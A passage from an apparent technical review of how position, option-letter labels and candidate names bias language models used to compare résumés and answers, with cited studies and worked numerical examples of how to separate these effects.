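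In another 1,024 comparisons per model, one candidate had a man's name and the other a woman's. The researchers took the favoured position in each tier from the same-gender comparisons and counted how often the candidate in that position won. GPT-4o-mini chose that candidate in 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs, barely less than the 93.6% in same-gender pairs. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 84.3% of mixed-gender pairs and Llama in 86.5%. (The paper's main text gives 72.3% for Llama, but its results by tier fit the 86.5% in the appendix.) Women won somewhat more often than men, most clearly with Claude 3 Haiku in the Best tier, where a woman listed first won 76% of the time and a man listed first won 34%. This was the one case where gender mattered more than order.

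### One ordinary name against another

The same experiments also showed a preference for particular names. Yin and colleagues had given their 30 fictional applicants common American names, all typical of white Americans, to keep social signals to a minimum. Claude 3 Haiku nevertheless chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials (64%). If the model were equally likely to choose either name and the trials were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 500 tests. The researchers picked this pair after seeing that these were the model's most and least preferred male names. Multiplying the probability by six, to account for the six possible pairs among the four male names, still gives only about 1%.

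The three-candidate lists gave similar results. Each name appeared 96 times, so a model whose choices didn't depend on names would choose each one about 32 times. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. Llama's choices varied less from name to name.

GPT-4o-mini chose all the names about equally often, which Yin and colleagues read as a sign of little or no name bias. An order effect could also explain this result. Each name appeared in each position equally often, so a model that almost always picks the middle candidate will pick each name about a third of the time, even if it prefers some names. The counts were more even than independent random choices would usually produce. When candidates were presented in pairs, GPT-4o-mini did show a slight preference among the male names. A strong order effect can therefore hide a name effect, which may appear once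 an employer corrects for order.

### Newer models

The three models in the résumé tests date from 2024, and many newer ones react much less to order. Lukassen and colleagues compared two models from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 pairs of answers to users' questions. Beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 decisions in the older models, and at most 6 in the newer ones. Their prompt told the models to ignore the order and to explain the choice briefly before giving it. A hiring prompt may not include these instructions.

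The effect was larger in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost far less to run, which makes them attractive for screening thousands of applicants. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, and all were sensitive to order. In the most sensitive model, reordering the candidates changed 24 more decisions per 100 than expected by chance.

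Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 models as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, though GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest biases even though they repeated their verdicts very reliably.

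The average rate at which a model chooses the first candidate can hide an order effect that changes direction. In the résumé pairs of Yin and colleagues, Llama chose the first candidate 82%, 83%, 8% and 0% of the time in the four tiers. The average is 43%, only 7 points from an even split, although Llama chose each tier's favoured position 89% of the time on average. Counting how many decisions change when the candidates swap places avoids this problem, as does reporting results for strong and weak candidates separately.

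The position a model favours also varies between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs of text summaries, and in 273 of them the model chose whichever summary came second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*. A low figure from a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that order won't affect how a model compares résumés.

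Hiring tests also differ in which position they find has the advantage. Rozado (2025) found that models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for first place in current models, but Roy and colleagues found an advantage for later places. The reversal between tiers might explain part of the difference, since the studies used candidates of different quality. Yin and colleagues repeated only their colour test on a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which chose the first colour 91% of the time in the best tier and 2% in the worst.

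### Possible causes

One explanation is how language models process text. A model uses attention, a calculation that determines how much each token draws on other tokens. In most models, a token can draw only on itself and what came before it, so early tokens feed into everything that follows. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this rule favours the beginning of the input more strongly with each layer of the model. Common methods of encoding word order also weaken attention to distant tokens, which favours recent text instead. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the connections that carry each token's own information from layer to layer. In its analysis, the beginning and end of the input often have the most influence and the middle the least, which would help explain why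 models overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

Experiments support this account when the task is to find information. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) tested models on looking up one entry in a list of 50 and attributed most of the position bias in their performance to uneven attention. In hiring, a model with the same weakness could miss the only mention of SQL in the eighth of fifteen résumés.

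The model's architecture is a poor explanation for the results by tier. The rules about which tokens can draw on which are the same for strong and weak résumés, yet the favoured position reversed between them. The colour question was one short sentence, with no long middle for the model to overlook, and GPT-4o-mini chose the middle of three colours 83% of the time in one tier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports another reversal, in which gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first option when it restated its answer freely and towards the last when it answered yes or no. Attention also depends on content, so the architecture may still contribute, but it can't determine which position is favoured by itself.

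Later training or the way software reads the answer may also matter. Clef, one of the typed decision models, is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the answers changed more than 8 per 100 of Clef's decisions beyond chance, compared with at most 6 per 100 for Qwen. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the difference comes from the retraining, the missing explanation or the different form of request and answer.

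Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare candidates with an implicit standard learned in training. Candidates above the standard would look better than they are, which would favour whoever comes first, while those below it would look worse, which would favour whoever comes later. This explanation fits the reversal between tiers, but they proposed it after seeing the reversal and haven't tested it. They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain the preference for the middle. One possible test is to keep the same two résumés and change the standard, for example by telling the model that most applicants are excellent or that most are poor. If the explanation is right, the favoured position should change.

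### Broken ties and overturned preferences

The order in which two candidates appear may only break a tie when the model has no preference between them, or it may make the model choose the candidate it otherwise ranks lower. To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues show a pair in both orders equally often and compare the results at temperatures 0 and 1. The table applies their definitions to Dunn.

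| | Dunn's wins at temperature 0 | Dunn's wins at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for Dunn | About 100% | More than 50% |
| Fragile preference for Dunn | About 50% | More than 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

At temperature 0, a result of 50% means that the model chose the same position in both orders, so each candidate won once. The model may still prefer one candidate, or it may have no preference between them, and only the results at temperature 1 can show which is true.

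Yin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a model values Lindqvist at 5 and Dunn at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. At temperature 0, Lindqvist wins 5.2 to 5.1 when she is first, and Dunn wins 5.3 to 5 when he is first, so the model looks indifferent. Now suppose temperature 1 adds random noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the first candidate's value. When Lindqvist is first, she wins unless the noise is below −0.1, so her chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. When Dunn is first, he wins unless the noise is below −0.3, so his chance is 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%. Averaged over both orders, Dunn wins (37.5% + 87.5%) / 2 = 62.5% of the time, which reveals the fragile preference for him.

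The researchers then ran 600 comparisons at temperature 1 for each of twelve résumé pairs, one per model and tier. The models had a statistically significant preference in five pairs. The clearest was Llama's, which chose one mediocre résumé over the other 66% of the time. In the other four, the preferred résumé was chosen 54% to 57% of the time, and the weakest of these preferences would not be significant after correcting for twelve tests. The models had a preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs.

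The other seven résumé pairs aren't necessarily ties. In four of them, the résumé in one position won at least 99% of the time in the main test, even at temperature 1. Each résumé then wins about half the comparisons whatever the model's preference, so the method is least able to detect an overturned preference where order has the most influence.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are mostly how models express indifference when they must choose. Averaging a model's answers over both orders, which turns "always the first" into a tie, predicted its other choices better. Order effects were also rarer in larger models, which had more definite preferences. Lukassen and colleagues' results partly fit this view. Across most of their tests, which covered other irrelevant changes as well as order, typed decision models reversed 30% of decisions made with less than 60% confidence,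 but only 3% of those made with more than 90%.

A forced choice can't fully explain the effect of order, because order also affected the models that Roy and colleagues tested, which could declare a tie. Their test is also better evidence that order can favor the weaker candidate, because they knew in advance which résumé was weaker. Yin and colleagues write that order can lead to the choice of an inferior option, but by "inferior" they mean the résumé that the model chose less often.

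Yin and colleagues consider tie-breaking relatively harmless. That may be true for the employer, since either candidate would do, but the effect on applicants depends on how the software orders the list. Du and Liu's lists were alphabetical by default, and under such a rule the same people would win or lose close decisions at every employer that used the same model.

### What answers at temperature 1 reveal

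Yin and colleagues say that a model truly prefers a candidate who wins significantly more than half the time at temperature 1, across both orders. They also propose repeated sampling at temperature 1 as a remedy. But temperature doesn't change the model's logits. At temperature 0 the model picks the option with the highest score, and sampling at temperature 1 only shows the same scores in more detail.

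The choice of temperature 1 doesn't affect which candidate the model prefers, at least when the first token determines the answer. Suppose Lindqvist's logit is 2 higher than Dunn's when she is listed first, and Dunn's is 3 higher than hers when he is listed first. Averaged over both orders, the model picks Dunn 50.8% of the time at temperature 0.5, 53.6% at temperature 1 and 54.3% at temperature 2. Temperature divides both leads by the same number, so the larger lead stays larger and Dunn comes out ahead at every temperature above zero.

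The size of the preference is harder to interpret, because two pairs with equally strong preferences can produce different percentages if order matters more in one of them. This complicates Yin and colleagues' suggestion that a candidate who wins 80% of the time has a stronger lead than one who wins 60%. In the logit example, Dunn's résumé is worth 0.5 more than Lindqvist's and first place is worth 2.5, so Dunn wins 53.6% of the time. Without any advantage for first place, the same lead would give Dunn 62% of the wins. Noise has a similar effect in the example with values of 5 and 5.1, where Dunn's share would fall from 62.5% to 55% if the noise ranged from −1 to 1.

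Calling the result a "true" preference also implies that the model has one consistent ranking behind its answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models repeatedly chose between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, with four wordings, both orders and random labels. If one ranking plus random noise explained the choices, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models' choices broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even within a single wording and order. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

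A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, though not for every model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found more consistency. It fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy, and these rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Both results can be true if the inconsistencies occur mostly in close choices, which is also where order matters most in hiring.

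Neither study used résumés. Running a hiring model at temperature 1 with the candidates in both orders shows which candidate it tends to choose under one particular prompt. To find out whether the model prefers that candidate more generally, a tester could reword the prompt, have the model score each résumé separately, and check whether it still favors the same candidate.

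## Separating the effect of a candidate's label from the effect of position

Prompts ordinarily label the first résumé "Candidate A", so a model that favours it could be responding to the label, the position or both. Swapping the résumés doesn't separate these effects if the labels stay in place, because whichever résumé moves to the top also becomes "A". *BayesJudge* shows mathematically that presenting pairs in both orders is enough to measure a model's position bias, but its argument assumes that the model has only one bias. If the first position always has the same label, the test measures the sum of the label and position biases. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, uses "A" for the first answer in its results. If GPT-4o-mini also saw that label in the prompt, its preference for the first answer on 21 of 29 questions could partly be a preference for "A".

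### Four presentations per pair

Suppose a model chooses between two equally qualified candidates, labeled "A" and "B". When "A" comes first, the model chooses the first candidate 66% of the time. When the tester swaps the labels but leaves the résumés in place, the model chooses the first candidate 58% of the time. On average, it chooses the first candidate (66% + 58%) / 2 = 62% of the time. It chooses "A" 66% of the time when "A" comes first and 42% when "A" comes second, an average of 54%. Compared with an even 50% split, being first therefore adds 12 percentage points and the label "A" adds 4. A tester who ran only the version with "A" first would have attributed all 16 points to position.

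Adding percentages works well near 50% but badly near 0% or 100%, where there is little room for a further change. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem. In this example it gives almost the same results, 62.1% for first place and 54.2% for "A".

A model rarely rates two real résumés exactly equal, so the tester also has to swap the order of the résumés. Each pair needs four presentations, because the résumés and the letters can each appear in two orders. The table uses the same invented example, with an added preference of 6 points for Lindqvist's résumé over Dunn's.

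| First résumé | Second résumé | Lindqvist wins | First place wins | "A" wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist, "A" | Dunn, "B" | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Lindqvist, "B" | Dunn, "A" | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| Dunn, "A" | Lindqvist, "B" | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Dunn, "B" | Lindqvist, "A" | 48% | 52% | 48% |
| Average | | 56% | 62% | 54% |

Averaging across all four presentations recovers the preferences for Lindqvist (6 points), first place (12) and "A" (4). With only two of the four, two of the preferences can't be separated. If Lindqvist always comes first and only the letters change, first place seems to win 68% of the time, which includes the 6 points for her résumé. If the résumés swap places but the first is always labeled "A", first place seems to win 66% of the time, which includes the 4 points for "A". If the candidates swap places but keep their letters, the figure for first place is correct,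 but "A" seems to win 60% of the time, which includes the 6 points for Lindqvist because she always has that letter. A tester with many pairs can use fewer presentations of each by assigning letters and places at random, so that strong résumés appear about equally often under each letter and in each place.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used this design to compare pairs of texts, for example on emotional intensity. The prompt called them "Text 1" and "Text 2", and the model answered "1" or "2". The researchers swapped the labels, the order, both or neither, and combined the four probabilities into one preference for each text. Combining them makes the comparison fairer, but a tester who wants to measure the biases has to look at the four results separately.

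Even with all four presentations, the results in the first example have a second possible explanation. Being first may add 16 points when the letters run in alphabetical order and only 8 when "B" comes before "A", with no preference for "A" itself. This would produce the same 66% and 58%. With only two letters, no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations, so the tester needs other labels.

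### Option letters in multiple-choice tests

Researchers first separated label bias from position bias in multiple-choice quizzes. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three sets of questions, including MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. On MMLU, Llama 30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to "A", and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to "D".

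To find out whether the letter or the position was responsible, they tried two changes. First, they shuffled the letters, so that a question might list its options as B, D, A and C. A preference for a letter survives shuffling, while a preference for a position spreads evenly over the letters. Second, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option.

Zheng and colleagues then calculated the model's accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer was "A", "B", "C" and "D", and took the standard deviation of the four figures. It would be close to zero for a model that ignores the letters and positions. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the imbalance. The imbalance remained with other labels, at 6.8 for lower-case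 letters, 3.8 for numbers and 8.1 for capital letters in brackets.

The result varied between models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced imbalance without letters, which suggests position bias. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters made the imbalance slightly worse on two of the three question sets, perhaps because label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

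Removing the labels isn't feasible in hiring, because the model would have to copy out a whole résumé to identify its choice. For open models, Zheng and colleagues avoided the need for writing by calculating the probability the model assigned to each option's text, adjusted for length. This works for a short answer, but a résumé is already in the prompt. Once a model has begun to copy it, almost every further token is predictable, so the average probability would be a poor guide to the model's choice. Even in quizzes, removing the letters usually made the models less accurate, and Zheng and colleagues advised against it.

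Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, counted how often a model's choice changed when they reversed the letters but left the options in place, reversed the options together with their letters, or reversed the options under fixed letters. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, order mattered more than letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

This seems to contradict the earlier result for GPT-3.5, but the two groups used different versions of that model and measured different things. Zheng and colleagues used a standard deviation to detect a consistent preference for certain letters. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, even if the changes favoured no letter or position overall.

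Their results for Llama 2 show most clearly why an ordinary swap isn't enough. On Winogrande, a set of questions with two options, the three sizes of the model changed their choices this often:

| Llama 2 model | Letters swap, options stay | Options swap places and keep their letters | Options swap places under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

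A model that always picks "A" will change its choice when the letters are swapped and the options stay in place, but not when the options move with their letters. The 13B model behaved almost exactly this way, although we can't tell from the figures which letter it favoured. The 7B model nearly always chose the same position. The ordinary swap, in the last column, gives 100% for both models, so it can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. All three models did no better than guessing on these questions, so the table shows how they behave when they don't know the answer. Wei and colleagues found that most models changed their choices less often on easier questions.

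### Fifteen résumés and the letters A to O

Du and Liu applied the distinction to recruitment by measuring the effects of a résumé's letter and its position separately. They used lists of fifteen résumés, labelled "A" to "O". Each list contained one résumé that a recruiter had approved and fourteen chosen at random from résumés with no recorded match to the job.

Both measurements use the model's accuracy, which depends on how high it ranks the approved résumé. The score for a list is 1 if that résumé comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average over many lists is the mean reciprocal rank.

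To isolate position, Du and Liu put the approved résumé in place j and shuffle the fifteen letters across the list. Each job gets its own random shuffle. In one list the résumé in first place might be "K", and in another "C". Over many jobs, every letter appears in place j about equally often, so a preference for particular letters should average out. In symbols, for a set T of lists,

preference for place j = (1/|T|) Σ P(label in place j | shuffled labels, approved résumé in place j),

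where the sum runs over the lists and P is the probability that the model selects that label. In practice, the mean reciprocal rank takes the place of this probability. The researchers repeat the measurement for all fifteen places and compare the results.

Isolating the label is harder. Suppose a tester wants to compare "A" with "C" in first place. If the first résumé in an ordinary list is relabelled "C", the third has to become "A", and the model might respond to that change too. Du and Liu avoid this by giving the approved résumé the capital letter under test and the other fourteen fixed lower-case labels, "a" to "n" in that order.

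With only three candidates, of whom Dunn is the approved one, the labels in a test of "A" would read:

- A, a, b
- a, A, b
- a, b, A

Dunn's résumé moves with the capital letter. The tester then repeats the three prompts with "D" in place of "A". The lower-case labels are the same in both tests, so any difference in the results must come from the capital letter. For a list of N candidates,

preference for label d = (1/N) Σⱼ [(1/|T|) Σ P(d | d in place j, lower-case labels elsewhere)].

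The inner sum averages over the lists and the outer sum over the places. A complete measurement would also cover every order of the résumés and every assignment of the labels. That would take far too many prompts, so Du and Liu use one prompt per place, which makes fifteen per job for each letter.

They applied both measurements to two versions of ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. They trained the plain version on lists of résumés in the standard way. For the redesigned version, called L3TR, they also changed how the model processes the list and randomised the labels during training.

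When the letter labels were in alphabetical order, the plain model did well if the approved résumé came first, mainly because that résumé was labeled "A". When the researchers shuffled the letters, this advantage vanished, and the model's preference for first place was comparatively low.

The plain model still had a strong position bias, but of a different kind. With shuffled letters, its mean reciprocal rank differed by 0.2081 between the best and worst positions, compared with 0.0140 for the redesigned model. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when a résumé slips from first to second, so the plain model's gap is equivalent to the approved résumé slipping from first to second in about 42 of every 100 lists, compared with about 3 for the redesigned model.

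The plain model's preference for a letter also depended on the letter's position in the list. It favored "A" most in first place, "D" in fourth and "G" in seventh, matching their places in the alphabet. The model seems to have linked each letter with a position. The résumé lists used in training contained only four candidates, so the model can't have learned from them to link "G" with seventh place. Alphabetical lists in ordinary text are a more likely source.

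Because of this link between letter and position, their effects can't be measured separately and added together. The link also makes the effect of position harder to measure, because shuffling moves most letters out of their alphabetical places, and a model that expects alphabetical order may rank candidates differently as a result. The shuffled test measures how much position matters when the letters are out of order, but an employer's prompt will usually have them in order.

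### Accuracy as a stand-in for preference

Du and Liu describe their results as preferences, but they always give the capital letter to the approved résumé. Accuracy could therefore rise because the model prefers "A" or because "A" helps it keep track of the right candidate. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would also have to give "A" to one of the other fourteen résumés. If an unsuitable candidate then moves up the ranking, the model prefers the letter itself.

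The test may also understate the biases in a real shortlist, because fourteen randomly chosen résumés are easy to reject, whereas candidates who had passed an earlier screening would all match the job posting.

The researchers tested only six of the fifteen letters ("A", "D", "G", "J", "M" and "O"), so their results don't show which letter the model favours most. A single capital among lower-case letters also stands out more than it would in an ordinary list. This affects all six letters, but not quite equally, because "O" is the only one without a lower-case counterpart among "a" to "n".

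Model size is another limit. Du and Liu didn't measure letter and position preferences separately for GLM-4, the large commercial model in the study, though it did better when the approved résumé was near either end of the list.

They read the small models' rankings from the probabilities of the first token, which can exaggerate a bias. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this method with written answers when models judged pairs of responses, and found that it overstated position bias in every condition tested. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and for those pairs the method returned whichever response came first. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini began this way on fewer than 3% of pairs. The method moved the measured position bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of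 ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would usually miss the problem.

Whether this matters for hiring depends on how the employer's software works. If it ranks applicants by first-token probabilities, a bias in those probabilities affects applicants even if the model's written answer would differ. If it uses the written answer, measurements based on the first token may overstate the bias. *Look at the Text* (2024) raised the same objection to the research on option letters, which had looked only at the first token. Du and Liu themselves note that later studies found written answers much more stable when the options change order.

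### Names, letters and first place in 22 models

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) measured label and position preferences in the written answers of 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Thirteen models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations, from carpenter to software engineer. For each job description, Rozado randomly drew two CVs for the same occupation and had every model choose the more qualified candidate.

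In the first experiment, each pair of CVs had a man's name on one and a woman's name on the other. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a better CV helped both genders equally. This produced 30,690 valid decisions. GPT-4o-mini extracted the chosen candidate's name from the models' explanations.

The table lists the results of the experiments that involved a choice between two candidates. The last row is a further analysis of the first experiment.

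| What distinguished the candidates | Result | Models with a significant preference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's or man's name | Woman chosen 56.9% | 22 of 22 |
| Name and a gender field | Woman chosen 58.9% | Not given |
| "Candidate A" for men, "Candidate B" for women | "A" chosen 52.3% | 12 for "A", 2 for "B" |
| "A" and "B" alternating between men and women | Men and women chosen equally often | None |
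| Pronouns after one candidate's name | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% | 17 of 22 |
| First or second place | First chosen 63.5% | 21 for first place |

The models chose women more often in all 70 occupations, though for carpenters the difference wasn't statistically significant. The preference tended to be stronger in occupations where more women work in the United States, with a correlation of 0.48. Neither larger models nor those that reason at length before answering were less biased. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" helped candidates of both genders slightly more than the letter "A" did.

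The remaining experiment had the models rate each CV by itself from 1 to 10. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), the preprint of the study, reports average ratings of 8.61 for men and 8.65 for women. The difference was significant across all models together but not for any single model. Rozado argues that biases can stay hidden when a model judges CVs in isolation and appear when it has to compare them. This is plausible, since even a tiny preference can decide a close choice. But the two experiments differed in task as well as format, because the rating prompt contained no job description and asked about suitability for "a professional role" in general.

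#### Whether "A" also came first

Rozado writes that each pair appeared twice with the candidates' positions swapped, so "Candidate A" came first in half of the presentations. The 52.3% is therefore an average over both positions, like the 54% in the invented example. If "Candidate A" had always come first, the 52.3% would combine the effect of the label with the effect of position.

The 63.5% for first place comes from the experiment with names, in which no candidate was called "A" or "B", so the letters can't have contributed to it. Rozado's study therefore gives a separate figure for each bias. First place raised a candidate's selection rate 13.5 points above an even split, about six times the effect of the letter. If the two effects add up, the first candidate would win 65.8% of the time in an ordinary prompt with "A" on top and 61.2% with "B" on top. Rozado didn't report results for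 these two cases, so we can't tell from the study whether the letter matters more in one place than in the other, as it did for Du and Liu's plain model.

The average for "A" also hides differences between models, since two significantly preferred "B". The exact number of models with a preference is uncertain because Rozado compared the shares of "A" and "B" as if they came from separate samples, although one determines the other. This makes the test statistic about 1.4 times as large as it should be. For all models together, it should be about 8.2 instead of 11.6, which is still far beyond what chance would produce. But for a single model with 1,400 decisions, the significance threshold before correction for multiple tests is a share of about 51.9%, when it should be about 52.6%. Each pair also appeared twice, so a test that treats the pair as the unit would be more reliable.

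### Equal results for men and women

When "A" always stood for a man, the models' preference for "A" looked like a small preference for men. When Rozado (2025) alternated the letters between men and women, every model chose men and women equally often. *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Rozado's summary for general readers, calls this the "expected rational outcome". But the result would have been the same if the models had been choosing irrationally.

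Suppose a model makes 2,000 choices between a man and a woman, with the man labelled "A" in half of them, and still picks "A" 52.3% of the time whichever gender has that label. It picks men 523 times as "A" and 477 times as "B", for a total of 1,000, and women the other 1,000 times. But it picks "A" 1,046 times and "B" only 954. The preference for "A" is as strong as before and now benefits men and women equally, so even a model that ignored the CVs and always answered "A" would pick equal numbers of men and women.

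The experiment couldn't reveal a gender bias either. Rozado had instructed the models that wrote the CVs to leave out names and other signs of gender. Once letters replaced the candidates' names, only Rozado's records showed who was a man and who was a woman, so the models choosing between them couldn't discriminate by gender. Rozado describes the experiment as a sanity check, and it does confirm that the earlier difference between men and women under fixed letters came from the letters.

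To find out whether the label preference remains, a tester has to count wins by letter instead of by gender. Alternating the letters across thousands of decisions makes the averages equal, but someone who applies only once and gets the letter "B" is still at a disadvantage.

### Letters that suggest a ranking

Rozado suggests that models may favour "Candidate A" because "A" and "B" imply a ranking. An A is a better school mark than a B, and people call their preferred option "plan A". A model could learn these associations from its training text and treat the letter as weak evidence of quality.

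If a model prefers "Candidate A" because it reads the letters as marks, it should also prefer "Candidate B" to "Candidate C" and "Candidate 1" to "Candidate 2". If it only tends to produce the token "A", there is no reason to expect these other preferences. Du and Liu's plain model doesn't fit the idea of letters as marks, because "D" worked best in fourth place, and a letter read as a poor mark should hurt a candidate in every position. That model seems to have treated the letters as places in a list, where "A" is no better than "D".

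Another test would be to ask which of two equal candidates to reject. A model that tends to write "A" will reject "A" more often, while a model that rates the candidate labeled "A" higher will reject "B" more often.

Rozado (2026), *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested this reversal for position but not for letters. Twenty models chose between two people in twelve situations where being chosen is good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and twelve where it is bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. In the gender experiment, the models picked the first person 57.2% of the time in the favourable situations, but order had little or no effect in the unfavourable ones. A tendency to name whoever came first should have led the models to pick the first person more often in the unfavourable situations too, while a tendency to rate the first person more highly should have led them to do so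 less often. Neither tendency alone explains the result, although the two could cancel out in the unfavourable situations. For an employer, a test in which the model selects candidates may therefore not predict what happens when it eliminates them.

### Numbered scales in newer models

Labels also matter when a model rates one applicant at a time, because the points on a rating scale have labels too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten recent models sort film reviews into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". One version of the prompt numbered the classes from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and the other reversed the numbers. At temperature zero, reversing the numbers changed the assigned class for between 8.5% of the reviews (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick).

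The researchers attribute all these changes to the reversal because they assume that a model at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Answers can vary even at that setting, so their second test is more informative. It compared reversing the order with sending the same prompt twice, both at temperature 0.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reversal changed 10.5% of the classifications and repetition changed none. For GPT-5.4, reversal changed 10% and repetition 5%. Reversal had a significantly larger effect than repetition in six of the ten models. In the other four, including both DeepSeek models, random variation was too large to tell whether reversal had an additional effect.

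As with film reviews, an employer who asks for résumé ratings from 1 to 5 must choose which end of the scale is best. Reversing the scale changes "very positive" from 5 to 1 but also moves it from the bottom of the printed scale to the top, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of position. To separate them, a tester could print the scale from 5 down to 1 without changing what each number means. Any shift in the ratings would then come from the order of the lines.

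## Names: the group a name suggests and the name itself

An applicant's name can affect a model's decision in two ways. It can suggest a gender, ethnicity or age, and the model may treat people from that group differently. The name is also a string of text, like the label "A", and the model may respond to how common it is in the training data or how many tokens it has. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials. Gender and ethnicity are poor explanations for this result, because both names suggest a white American man.

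Most audits swap names from different groups and attribute any change in the decision to the group. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, use the names Emily and Emilee to show why this attribution is risky. The names are nearly the same to a human reader, but a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep "Emily" whole and split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

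### Single-token names

Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12 models, and 23,095 were a single token in at least one. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya, so two names with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in another.

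White and Asian names are also more likely than Black names to be a single token. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear group association, at least one tokenizer had a single token for 47.2% of white names, 46.4% of Asian names and 17.6% of Black names. The share was highest for white men's names (64.8%) and lowest for Black women's names (12.1%). Rarer and longer names are more likely to be split, but this explains only part of the gap. At equal frequency and length, the odds that a Black name was a single token were 0.42 times those of a white name. An audit that compares typical white men's names with typical Black women's names therefore often also compares single-token names with split ones.

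An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, had already tested whether token count could account for apparent racial bias. They put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and gave the questions to BERT, a much older model. For each name, they recorded how often wrong answers containing a given word misled the model. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled it. They then checked whether a simple classifier could use these results to tell two sets of names apart.

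In most comparisons, the classifier could tell the two sets of names apart almost perfectly from BERT's responses, both when the names shared a race and gender but differed in token count and when they had equal token counts but differed in race. Race and token count therefore each affected BERT's responses when the other stayed fixed. The results were weaker for two other models of that period, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The classifier shows only that BERT responded differently to the two sets, not which set it treated better.

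Nayeem and Rafiei looked for an advantage in three small, newer models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same race and gender, matched for frequency and length. Partway through the model's computation, they read off the probabilities of a set of adjectives describing the candidate and calculated

score = Σ P(adjective) × weight,

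where the weight runs from −5 for the least favourable adjectives to 5 for the most favourable. In a hiring prompt, single-token names scored 0.072 higher on average, with a 95% interval of 0.055 to 0.091, and the gap was positive in all eight combinations of race and gender. By the time the models reached their output, however, the hiring gap had changed sign. Token count leaves a trace inside the model, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that Emily would get more interviews than Emilee. Token count may also stand in for something else, since the researchers could match names only on their frequency among Florida voters, and a model's training text may contain them in other proportions.

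### Swapping names within a group and between groups

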